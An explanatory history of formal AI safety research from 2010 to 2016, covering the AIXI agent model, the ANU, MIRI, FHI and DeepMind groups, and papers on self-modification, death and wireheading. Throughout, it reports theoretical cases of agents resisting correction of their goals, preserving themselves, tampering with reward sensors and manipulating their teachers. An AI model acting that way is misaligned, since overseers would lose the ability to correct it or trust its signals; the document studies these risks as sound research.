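# Research groups and venues behind early formal AI safety papers, 2010–2016

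## What formal AI safety meant in 2010, and the agent model behind it

Formal AI safety is research that states problems about an AI system's goals or controllability in mathematics and tries to prove results about them. A typical question is whether a machine built to pursue some goal would let its operators switch it off. Between 2010 and 2016, a few dozen people wrote most of these papers, which were about hypothetical machines. They worked mainly at a university group in Canberra, a small non-profit in California, an institute at Oxford and a start-up in London.

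Engineers already checked software by testing it or by using formal methods, which prove mathematically that a particular program meets its specification. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) pointed out in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* that both approaches need an existing system to work on. The formal AI safety papers instead analyzed what whole classes of future machines would do, given only their mathematical structure.

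### Agents, rewards and utility functions

Most of these papers start from the same model, in which an agent receives observations and chooses actions to score well on some measure. Everything outside the agent is the environment. In each cycle, the agent acts, and the environment then returns an observation and a number called the reward. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns how to act from these rewards. It sees how much reward follows each action it takes, but isn't told which action was right.

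In *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Shane Legg, a doctoral student who later co-founded DeepMind, gave a simple example, a game with two 50-cent coins. Someone tosses the coins, and before they settle a player guesses how many will show heads. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation and the money won is the reward. Two fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so a player who always guesses one earns an average of 50 cents a round, against 25 cents for always guessing none or always guessing two. If the coins are biased so that each lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing two earns the most, and a player who does not know the bias has to learn it by playing.

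"Earn as much as possible" is still too vague, because it leaves out when the reward arrives. Legg compared an agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle with one that earns 0.1 per cycle for 90 cycles, while it looks for something better, and 1 per cycle after that. After 100 cycles the first agent is ahead, 50 to 19, but after 1,000 the second is ahead, 919 to 500. So the theorist has to set either a lifetime for the agent or a discount, which gives later rewards less weight. If each cycle's reward is weighted at a constant fraction of the one before, the second agent comes out ahead only when that fraction is above about 0.991.

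A utility function is a more general scoring rule. It gives each possible outcome or history a number, which the agent tries to maximise. Adding up the rewards is one such rule, but a coin player could instead have a utility function that counts the heads that turn up, with no payment from anyone. Much of the later work depended on this difference between reward and utility. A reward reaches the agent through some channel, and an agent that maximises the number coming through may do better by tampering with the channel than by guessing well.

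### The AIXI rule

The coin player faces one unknown, the bias. Marcus Hutter, a physicist by training who worked at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute near Lugano, asked the more general question of what the best agent would do if it knew only that some computer program could generate its environment. He gave a first answer in April 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The ideal agent later became known as AIXI, and the theory around it is called universal AI.

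The agent model combined two bodies of theory that Hutter, in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), called "otherwise unconnected". Sequential decision theory explains how to plan when the probabilities are known. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin began in the 1960s, provides a way to assign probabilities when they are unknown. Kolmogorov measured the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Solomonoff applied the same idea to prediction by treating every program as a hypothesis about where the data come from and giving shorter programs more weight.

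AIXI does this for an agent that can also act. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaging over every program that fits the history so far and giving each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. The whole rule fits on one line, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

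The equation is easiest to read from the right. q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Given q and the agent's actions a, it outputs a string of observations o and rewards r. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce a particular string. A program that contradicts what the agent has already seen cannot produce that string, so it drops out of the sum, and this is the only way the agent learns. The square bracket contains the rewards from the present cycle, k, to the last one, m. The alternating maxima and sums represent planning. The agent picks the best action, averages over the observations and rewards that may follow, picks the best reply to those, and so on to the end of its life. A chess computer looks ahead in much the same way, except that it knows the rules of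 chess from the start.

Suppose, for example, that there are only three programs, of 2, 3 and 5 bits, with weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The next observation contradicts the 2-bit program, which is eliminated even though it had the largest weight. The remaining weights add up to 5/32. Dividing each by that total gives the 3-bit program a probability of 80% and the 5-bit program 20%. The 3-bit program is four times as probable because it is two bits shorter.

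Suppose the agent has one cycle left and must press one of two buttons. The 3-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for the left button and nothing for the right, and the 5-bit program predicts the reverse. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left button and 0.2 for the right, so AIXI presses left. But if the 5-bit program predicts a reward of 5 for the right button, that button's expected reward is 1.0 and AIXI presses it, despite an 80% probability of getting nothing. When many cycles remain, AIXI also takes into account the value of learning which program is true, which a single press reveals, so it needs no separate instruction to explore.

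Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible, but other agents can beat it in particular environments. AIXI has the highest expected reward when averaged over all computable environments with these weights, as *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains. Legg retold Hutter's example of two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward and the other to none, with no way back. An agent that starts out ignorant can only guess. The weights also depend on which universal computer one picks for U, and this choice matters more than Hutter had hoped. With a badly chosen one, AIXI may never come to act optimally, a result that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) credits to work by Jan Leike, Hutter and Laurent Orseau.

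### Why nobody can run AIXI, and why theorists used it anyway

To follow the rule exactly, a computer would have to check which of infinitely many programs fit the history. Worse, some programs run for ever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can identify them.

A weaker hope was that a computer could approximate AIXI's choices, giving a provisional answer at every moment and eventually the right one. Mathematicians call such a quantity limit-computable, and Hutter applied the word in 2012 to the version of AIXI with a fixed lifetime. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI with an unending future, as Hutter had originally defined it, is not limit-computable. They found two causes. Two actions may have exactly the same value, and it is hard to establish that they are tied, even though either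 would do. The original definition of value also assumed that the agent survives for ever. An agent that only needs to come within a small margin of the best value does not have to detect ties, and a different definition of value removes the second problem. With both changes, a computer can approximate the agent, though only in principle.

In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) constructed a cut-down version of the agent, but even that was far from practical. It outperforms any other agent limited to programs of length l and computing time t, but its own computing time grows as t times 2 to the power l. For programs of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, 2 to the power l is roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. Cruder approximations did run, and by 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues had one that learned noughts and crosses,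 a simplified poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

This did not trouble the safety theorists much, because they had no plan to build AIXI. Muehlhauser and Hibbard defended the practice as "exploratory engineering", a term they took from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued from known physical law that people could write an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin, long before anyone had the tools. AIXI allows a similar kind of argument about machines because it is fully defined. A theorist can work out what the agent would do in a given situation. If it would do something disastrous, the reason cannot be a shortage of computing power, so faster hardware will not fix the problem. Muehlhauser and Hibbard conceded that some experts saw no route to human-level AI in approximations of AIXI, and preferred variants that a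 finite computer could run. They wrote that the safety results they described did not depend on infinite computation.

Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and rewards that combine its battery level with marks from a teacher. He asked whether it would "take drugs", that is, hack its own reward. He thought it probably wouldn't, since death would cut its long-term reward, but referred readers to a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, whose delusion box lets an agent replace its own observations. His questions also covered the robot manipulating or threatening its teacher for higher marks, and whether pure reward maximisers are "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers" or would be friendly. Hutter called many such questions "essentially unexplored", but because AIXI is exactly defined, mathematics might settle them.

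The model leaves out some of what safety researchers most wanted to study. In the formula, the agent stands outside its environment and exchanges signals with it, so nothing in the environment can damage the agent, rewrite it or switch it off. A theorist who wants to study shutdown or self-modification has to alter the model first. Another gap is that ordinary probability theory assumes an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real machine does. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists these gaps and the extensions meant to fill them. Such extensions make up a fair part of the work from 2010 to 2016.

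Researchers still use AIXI. Genewein and colleagues, among them Hutter, Legg and Orseau, call it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, and compare it to thermodynamics, which does not directly provide a recipe for a combustion engine. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, a paper from April 2026, describes an AIXI-style planner that hands control to a mentor whenever its expected future reward falls below a threshold.

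### What people had argued by 2010

The safety concerns came from other work, mostly written in prose. Steve Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* online in November 2007 and published it in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Omohundro argued that a machine with a harmless goal could still be harmful, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that continues to exist, has plenty of resources and keeps the same goal. A sufficiently advanced system of any design would therefore tend to protect itself, acquire resources, improve itself and guard its utility function against modification. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

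The argument is persuasive up to a point, but "any design" is a strong claim to make without a theorem. Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that have an incentive to change their utility functions, and Everitt and colleagues describe how this could happen. An agent could benefit from changing its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. Whether the drives appear depends on the situation and on exactly what the agent maximises, and a formal model can settle that kind of question.

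Eliezer Yudkowsky had started instead with the question of what goal to give the machine. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) to build safe advanced AI. He expected the first AI able to improve itself to gain something close to absolute physical power, so the outcome would depend on whether it was "Friendly", meaning benevolent and on the whole beneficial to humanity. Burden and colleagues describe two of his proposals in their history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023). In the first, the AI's main goal is to become friendlier, and it refines its notion of friendliness from experience. In the second, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the AI carries out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", wherever those wishes agree. Yudkowsky does not specify how much agreement is enough, and Burden and colleagues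 read the proposal as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint. In 2008 Legg observed that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal.

Legg's thesis, which Hutter supervised, came closest to connecting the mathematics with the worry about safety. It formally defines an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI has the top score by construction. The measure ranks agents by ability, regardless of what the rewards are for, so a high score doesn't imply good behaviour. Everitt and colleagues later concluded that when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one with the clearly higher score will typically get its way.

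In the last chapter, Legg discussed whether such machines could exist and what to do about them. Legg argued that the brain is unlikely to be the upper limit of intelligence, since signals cross a microchip about four million times faster than they travel along a nerve fibre. No known route to machine intelligence was sure to work, but it wasn't obvious that all of them would fail, and Legg thought the stakes were high enough that even a small probability was reason to start thinking about what to do. Legg warned that ethical thinking had usually lagged behind technology, and that people who waited until intelligent machines looked imminent would have too little time. Legg admitted that the subject was "almost taboo" among researchers.

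The thesis also records an early contact between the two camps. SIAI had put a text by Hutter on its list of core readings, and Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, was looking into whether AIXI could help in studying the safety of intelligent machines. Little more had been done by then. In his 2012 survey of the theory's first decade, Hutter singled out only two papers, both from 2011, as "recent" formal or semi-formal work that offered answers to the social questions.

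### The four groups and the field around them

Hutter moved to the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, where a group of students and colleagues worked directly on universal AI. SIAI, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, developed a programme called agent foundations. It covered basic theory for reliable agents, including how an agent should reason about itself and about mathematical statements it has not proved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and it came to AI safety through the study of threats to human survival. It closed in 2024. Legg helped found DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. The company set out to build general learning systems and also took up safety research.

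The groups' interests overlapped, but their terms often differed. When Everitt and colleagues compared the research agendas in 2018, ANU's list included corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. MIRI's agent foundations agenda listed the same problem as "error-tolerance", and the lists for FHI and DeepMind included a closely related one, "interruptibility".

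Mainstream machine learning in 2010, centred on conferences such as NIPS and ICML, was far larger than these groups and focused on other problems. Its products were already in wide use, though mostly out of sight. Legg mentioned software that read handwritten addresses at the sorting office, watched credit card transactions for fraud, filtered spam and graded apples for the supermarket. Each program did one job. Hutter described most AI research in computer science as bottom-up work, in which people improve an algorithm, try it on toy problems and gradually widen its uses. He added that the machine learning community was largely not interested in general intelligence.

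Reinforcement learning was the branch closest to AIXI, but even its usual assumptions were much more restrictive. Researchers commonly assumed that the present state of the environment contains everything relevant to what happens next, and that the agent can always recover from a mistake. Both assumptions can hold for a simulated robot finding its way across a grid. The second fails for the two unmarked doors and for any irreversible accident.

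Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, began to displace the older methods in 2012. Burden and colleagues date its breakthrough to that year and attribute it to better hardware. In February 2012, Hutter wrote of the hundreds of arcade games from the 1980s that it would be "sensational if a single algorithm could learn them all" by trial and error. He thought a variant of the AIXI approximation might manage it. Within a few years, DeepMind had a single algorithm that reached human level on most of the Atari games that researchers tried, but it was a neural network rather than a variant of the AIXI approximation.

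## The universal AI group at the Australian National University

### From Lugano to Canberra

Hutter worked at IDSIA from 2000 to 2006. Much of what he published there was about prediction, and a typical theorem bounded the total error a Solomonoff-style predictor makes while learning what process generates its data. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists Jan Poland, Alexey Chernov, Daniil Ryabko and Legg among his co-authors from those years. Legg and Hutter published a formal measure of machine intelligence in 2005.

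In 2006 Hutter moved to Canberra, where he worked at ANU and at NICTA, a national research centre for computing. He describes his research in all these posts as a "mathematical top-down approach to AI" (*HomePage of Marcus Hutter*). He defined the ideal agent first, proved what it can and cannot do, and then looked for versions that a computer could run.

The group was small, and doctoral students wrote many of its papers. Tor Lattimore studied what it means for an agent to learn to act optimally in an unknown environment, and how to discount future rewards so that the agent does not later abandon its own plans. Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied optimistic agents, which explore by acting as if they were in the most favourable environment they still consider possible. Mayank Daswani and Phuong Nguyen worked on more practical learning methods. Jan Leike began publishing with Hutter in 2014 and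 proved several negative results about AIXI and Solomonoff's method of prediction. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and Jarryd Martin joined the safety work towards the end of the period. Laurent Orseau collaborated from outside the group. Everitt's *Controlling Arbitrarily Intelligent Systems* (2016) names Orseau as a supervisor alongside Hutter and Stephen Gould, a computer vision researcher.

Little of this work was about safety. ML Anthology lists 29 papers by Hutter and co-authors from 2010 to 2016, and none has "safety" in its title. Some were still relevant to safety. In 2013, for example, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter published a paper on knowledge-seeking agents, which gain utility from acquiring information about their environment and so need no reward signal. In 2015 Everitt, Leike and Hutter extended two rival theories of rational choice to sequences of decisions, and a year later Everitt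 and Hutter counted that paper among approaches to AI safety.

Safety became an explicit subject at AGI-16, the conference on artificial general intelligence held in New York in July 2016. dblp's bibliography page for the proceedings, *9. AGI 2016*, lists three papers from the group on pages 1 to 32. MIRI called them "AI alignment papers" in a newsletter posted on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. One of the three came out of a MIRIx workshop, a local event linked to MIRI. Hutter had chaired the 2010 conference in Lugano, near his old institute, according to the AGI Conference's *Kurzweil Prizes* page.

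### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

Omohundro argued in 2008 that an advanced agent would protect its utility function from change. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised this argument and proved that it holds only for agents that anticipate the effects of self-modification and evaluate the future with their current utility function.

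A real machine may find a way to reprogram itself, which the standard agent model does not allow for. Everitt and colleagues therefore gave each action a second part, with which the agent chooses something about itself for the next cycle. In one version of the model it chooses its policy, meaning its rule for selecting actions, and in the other it chooses its utility function. The agent can leave itself unchanged by choosing the policy or utility function it already has.

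Their running example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its reward, between 0 and 1, depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. The designers expect it to look for good moves, but the interface has a bug, and the agent discovers a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Whether the agent types the command depends on how it values the future. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts events as if its present policy will go on choosing, whatever it does to itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it takes into account that its modified self will choose the later actions. In slightly simplified notation, the three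 values of an action in cycle t are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{present policy}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{present policy}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{future policies}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here hₖ is everything the agent has done and observed up to cycle k, and γ is the discount. The agent's present utility function is uₜ, and uₖ₊₁ is whichever one it has after cycle k. 𝔼 is an average over possible futures, and the words beside it indicate whose choices the agent expects in those futures.

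Some invented numbers for the chess player make the difference visible. Suppose the discount is 0.9, so a steady utility of 1 per move adds up to 10. Proper play earns an average of 0.5 per move, a total of 5. After the rewrite the agent no longer cares which moves it makes, and by the original standard it earns only 0.1 per move, a total of 1. Counting from the next move, the three agents compare their options like this:

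| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites the goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues proved a general theorem for each row. For a hedonistic agent, always switching to the utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy, because no other policy can have a higher value. Its behavior after the switch is less certain. It might be indifferent to being shut down. In the worst case, its only aim would be to survive and keep its perfect score, and it could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no incentive to change its goal or to avoid changing it, so it might damage its own circuits by accident. A designer who thinks of the agent as separate from its environment will typically build an ignorant one.

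The theorem about realistic agents is the reassuring one. If the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic measure, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by the original utility function. The proof goes one cycle at a time. Suppose an agent with an optimal policy is considering a successor that would act badly after some observation. Every observation has a probability above zero in the model, so the bad response makes adopting the successor strictly worse than keeping a good policy, and an optimal agent never adopts it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its program to run faster.

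Bill Hibbard, who worked outside the four main groups, had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Hibbard assumed that an agent modifies itself only when this strictly increases its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that this establishes only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is true of ignorant agents too. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. This is more useful for safety because a designer wants to know that things cannot go wrong.

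The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know exactly what each modification will do to it. Its beliefs about the world and all the utility functions available to it must not depend on the modifications themselves, so a designer cannot simply attach a penalty to rewriting. The model also lets the agent make any modification at any time, which exaggerates what a real machine could do but strengthens the positive result. The theorem covers only situations the agent reaches, so a later policy could contain terrible instructions for situations that never come up.

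Even where the theorem applies, the agent keeps whatever goal the designers first gave it. If they later want to correct a mistake in that goal, a realistic agent will resist, which is the problem of corrigibility. If they intended the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove any exploration that lowers its expected utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess player keeping its goal and hacking the program that reports the score.

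The assumption of perfect choice also matters. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that the option to self-modify is no longer harmless once an agent's rationality is limited. This may be because the cycle-by-cycle proof relies on each version of the agent being optimal to guarantee that the next one is, and that guarantee is lost if a version chooses even slightly wrongly, as every real system does.

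### Death as missing probability

In the second AGI-16 paper, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed reading a shortfall in AIXI's probabilities as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die. AIXI averages over all programs, and some of them stop producing output. Once a program stops, it predicts no next observation, so AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call a set of probabilities with this kind of shortfall a semimeasure. For years, the shortfall had been a technical nuisance.

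Suppose AIXI gives a 60% probability to a reward of 1 in the next cycle and a 30% probability to a reward of 0, and these are the only two things it could observe. The remaining 10% is the chance of death. In symbols, the probability of death after a given history and action is

$$L = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid \text{history, action}),$$

where e runs over everything the agent might observe, including the reward, and ν is its model of the environment. The reading fits the formal definition of an agent. A policy takes a history ending in an observation and returns an action, so if no observation arrives, the agent can't act again.

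Martin and colleagues compared this with a more familiar representation of death, as a state the agent enters and never leaves. They proved that the two give every policy the same value if the reward in the death state is always 0. This is because expected reward is a sum over possible futures, and a missing future and a future of zero rewards both add nothing to it. An agent built on a semimeasure thus behaves as if death were worth exactly zero, even though nobody specified that value.

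This means that shifting every reward by the same amount can change what the agent does. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either stay where it is, receiving 0.4 in every cycle, or jump off a cliff and die for certain. With the discount weights scaled to add up to 1, staying is worth 0.4 and jumping is worth 0, so the agent stays. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, ordinary reinforcement learning is unaffected, because every option loses the same amount. Here, staying falls to −0.6 but death is still worth 0, because there is no reward to subtract from, so the agent jumps.

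Martin and colleagues proved two general results about an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that means certain, immediate death, as long as some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes a certainly and immediately fatal action whenever one is available. The results differ because death has a value of 0, which is the worst possible outcome when rewards are between 0 and 1, as is usual, and the best when they are between −1 and 0.

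AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it does this badly. Suppose the real environment has a 10% chance of killing the agent in every cycle. AIXI also considers a safe environment that is identical except that death never happens and the other probabilities are scaled up to sum to one. Survival is more likely in the safe environment, so each cycle that AIXI survives cuts the odds on the dangerous one by a tenth. If it gave the two equal weight at first, it favours the safe one by about 8 to 1 after 20 cycles. Only its own death could correct the mistake, and it learns nothing from dying. Martin and colleagues proved that on the path AIXI actually follows, its estimate of the chance of death tends to zero whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that other actions would kill it, because it gets no evidence that actions it never tries are safe.

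Martin and colleagues suggested that their result on rewards could be used for safety. Bostrom had discussed tripwires, mechanisms that shut a system down when it does something forbidden, but a clever agent might find a way around any explicit rule. An agent with negative rewards would instead try to end its own existence, and would do so once it became competent enough, before it could improve itself much further. Martin and colleagues called the idea tentative and acknowledged that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard, because someone has to give it a safe way to destroy itself. The effect also depends on the agent using probabilities that add up to less than 1, with the missing probability treated as the chance of death. If the probabilities add up to 1, the designer would have to model death explicitly and choose a reward for it. The paper shows that a seemingly harmless change of reward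 scale may not be harmless when an agent's model allows for its own death.

### Tampering with the reward

In the third paper, the agent leaves its goal alone and corrupts the signal that reaches it, which researchers call wireheading. The chess player would do this by rigging its sensor to report a win. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an agent that treats reward as evidence about what its designers want, rather than as the thing to maximise. The agent predicts the reward in each state of the world in two ways, once by forecasting what the sensor will report and once from its beliefs about which utility function is the true one. Everitt and Hutter assumed that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor works. If the agent rigs the sensor to show 1, it forecasts a 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about utility still leave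 the reward uncertain. They allowed the agent to choose only actions that keep the predictions in agreement, and proved that the observed reward then drops out of its calculation, which removes the incentive to tamper. They tested the idea on a toy world with 20 states, in some of which the sensor was faulty. A standard reinforcement learner always went to a state where the sensor showed the maximum reward of 3, while under most settings the new agent could choose only states with a working sensor. The theorem covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to guarantee the assumed agreement in a realistic system.

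### The prize-winning theory and where it appeared

In 2016 Leike won the Best Student Paper award at the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) for a paper with Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter. Leike was by then at the Future of Humanity Institute, which noted in its announcement that he had done the research before starting there. The paper addressed some of the problems with AIXI that Leike and Hutter had identified the year before.

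In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI can behave very badly if its initial weights are badly chosen. For example, if the weights strongly favour environments in which any departure from a foolish routine ends all reward, and the routine itself earns a little, AIXI keeps to the routine and never finds out that departing from it would not have ended the reward. Leike and Hutter also showed that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends on the same arbitrary choice of weights, and concluded that their results undermined all the existing arguments for AIXI's optimality.

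*On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017), a short version of the prize paper, describes the repair. AIXI plans for the weighted average of all the environments it considers possible. Under Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, the agent picks one environment at random, with a probability equal to its current belief in it, and acts as if that environment were real for a while before drawing again. It has to keep each draw long enough to test that environment fairly. For example, with a discount of 0.99, the next 459 cycles contain 99% of the total weight, so the agent might keep one draw for that long. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero, whichever environment in the class is the real one.

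This guarantee poses problems for safety. It only concerns the distant future, so the agent may behave badly for any finite length of time. An agent that has fallen into a trap also counts as optimal, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Worse, an agent that is sure to find the best rewards has to investigate the traps too, in case one of them contains something valuable. Leike and colleagues concluded that in environments where mistakes can't be undone, an agent either gets caught in a trap or fails to be optimal in this sense. They could limit its total losses only by assuming that it can recover from its mistakes.

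IJCAI, a large general AI conference, published the short version by Leike and colleagues in its "Best Sister Conferences" track in 2017. By then the group's theory was well established in specialist venues. Of the 29 papers from 2010 to 2016 in ML Anthology's list, 14 appeared at Algorithmic Learning Theory, a small conference for mathematical work. Three appeared at AAAI, another large general AI conference, and two each at UAI and COLT, the main conference on learning theory. One appeared at ICML and none at NIPS, although Hutter had published at NIPS in 2001, 2007 and 2009.

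The three AGI-16 papers are not among the 29 because the list does not cover the AGI conference. So reviewers at established venues regularly accepted the group's mathematics, while the work it presented as safety research appeared at a smaller meeting with a different audience. That work drew modest attention, with 11 citations in the Scopus index for the self-modification paper by Everitt and colleagues and 23 for *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*.

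### After 2016

The separation did not last. In 2018 IJCAI published the *AGI Safety Literature Review* by Everitt, Gary Lea and Hutter. Hutter moved to DeepMind in London in 2019 and kept an honorary professorship at ANU. He and Michael Cohen later published safety theory in established venues. ML Anthology lists *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* at AAAI in 2020 and *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* at COLT the same year. In 2025 UAI published *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, which Cohen and Hutter wrote with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known mainstream AI researchers.

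Hutter's textbook *Introduction to Universal AI* came out in 2024. That year he also gave a keynote on artificial superintelligence (ASI), "ASI Safety via AIXI", at the Australian AI Safety Forum. He still drew on the 2016 papers in a talk discussed in the forum post *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, using the paper on death and a theorem that an unconstrained agent would wirehead.

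In November 2025 Hutter lectured on AIXI at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's six-week programme *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*. His abstract describes a theory that "reduces all conceptual AI problems to pure computational questions". His own group's papers make this claim hard to accept for safety problems. A designer with more computing power would still not know which initial weights to give AIXI, what reward to attach to death, or how to make a realistic agent accept a correction to its goal.

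## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's turn to mathematics

### What the staff were doing in February 2011

While Hutter's students were proving theorems in Canberra, SIAI was still mainly an advocacy organisation. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, asked Jasen Murray and others at the institute what each person was working on. Yudkowsky was turning online essays on rationality into two books. Michael Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as nutrition. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications, and Murray ran a programme for visitors who stayed a few months at a time. Peter de Blanc, a research fellow, hoped to place "a paper or two" at AGI-11, that year's AGI conference, and Steve Rayhawk was writing a position paper for it.

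Some of this work was already theoretical. The staff told Karnofsky that one of their main questions was how to build something that can keep rewriting its own source code "while holding a constant overall goal". But they described publishing mostly as a way to gain prestige. Yudkowsky planned to attend AGI-11 to make connections for a future team that would build a friendly AI. Karnofsky objected that their publications had been in philosophy and that he saw few impressive achievements. They answered that trying to publish in academic journals was one way of challenging themselves. They were less sure about patents and products, because generally useful knowledge about building AGI might help someone else build an unfriendly one first.

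### The first papers

Google hosted AGI-11 in Mountain View, California. The organisers received more than 100 submissions and accepted 27% as full papers, or 52% counting posters. The conference's *Papers* page lists Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* and Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value*. Murray had noted that de Blanc submitted a paper, but the page lists nothing by de Blanc.

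Yudkowsky was a full-time employee of the institute. It is safer to call Dewey an associate than a member of staff. He was not among the people Murray named in February, and the conference list gives no affiliations and links to the paper on Dewey's own website.

In his paper, Yudkowsky argued in prose that human values have many parts, so a simple goal that omits some of them would lead to a future people would not want. He concluded that the machine would have to learn the values in detail. Dewey expressed a similar idea in the agent model. He replaced the reward-maximising agent with a value learner, which starts with a pool of possible utility functions and treats its observations as evidence about which one is right. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the pool.

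Suppose a cleaning robot finds papers on a desk. It gives a 70% probability to a utility function that scores throwing them away at 1, and 30% to one that scores it at −10. The average is −2.3, so the robot leaves the papers alone. The designers don't have to write down the right utility function, but they must specify what counts as evidence for it, which may be nearly as hard. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 proposal for preventing wireheading built on a similar idea.

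In May 2011 de Blanc posted *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* on the preprint archive arXiv, listing SIAI as his affiliation. In it, de Blanc (2011) asked what happens to a goal when the agent's model of the world changes. An agent that models the world with classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds to an atom, so its utility function would no longer determine which states are good. AIXI avoids this problem because its goal concerns only its reward, but de Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the agent may manipulate the reward signal.

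His proposal was to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, and then apply the old utility function. To find a translation, a program searches for a pair of tables, one in each direction, that let either model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. De Blanc tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

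| Location in the new model | Matching location in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

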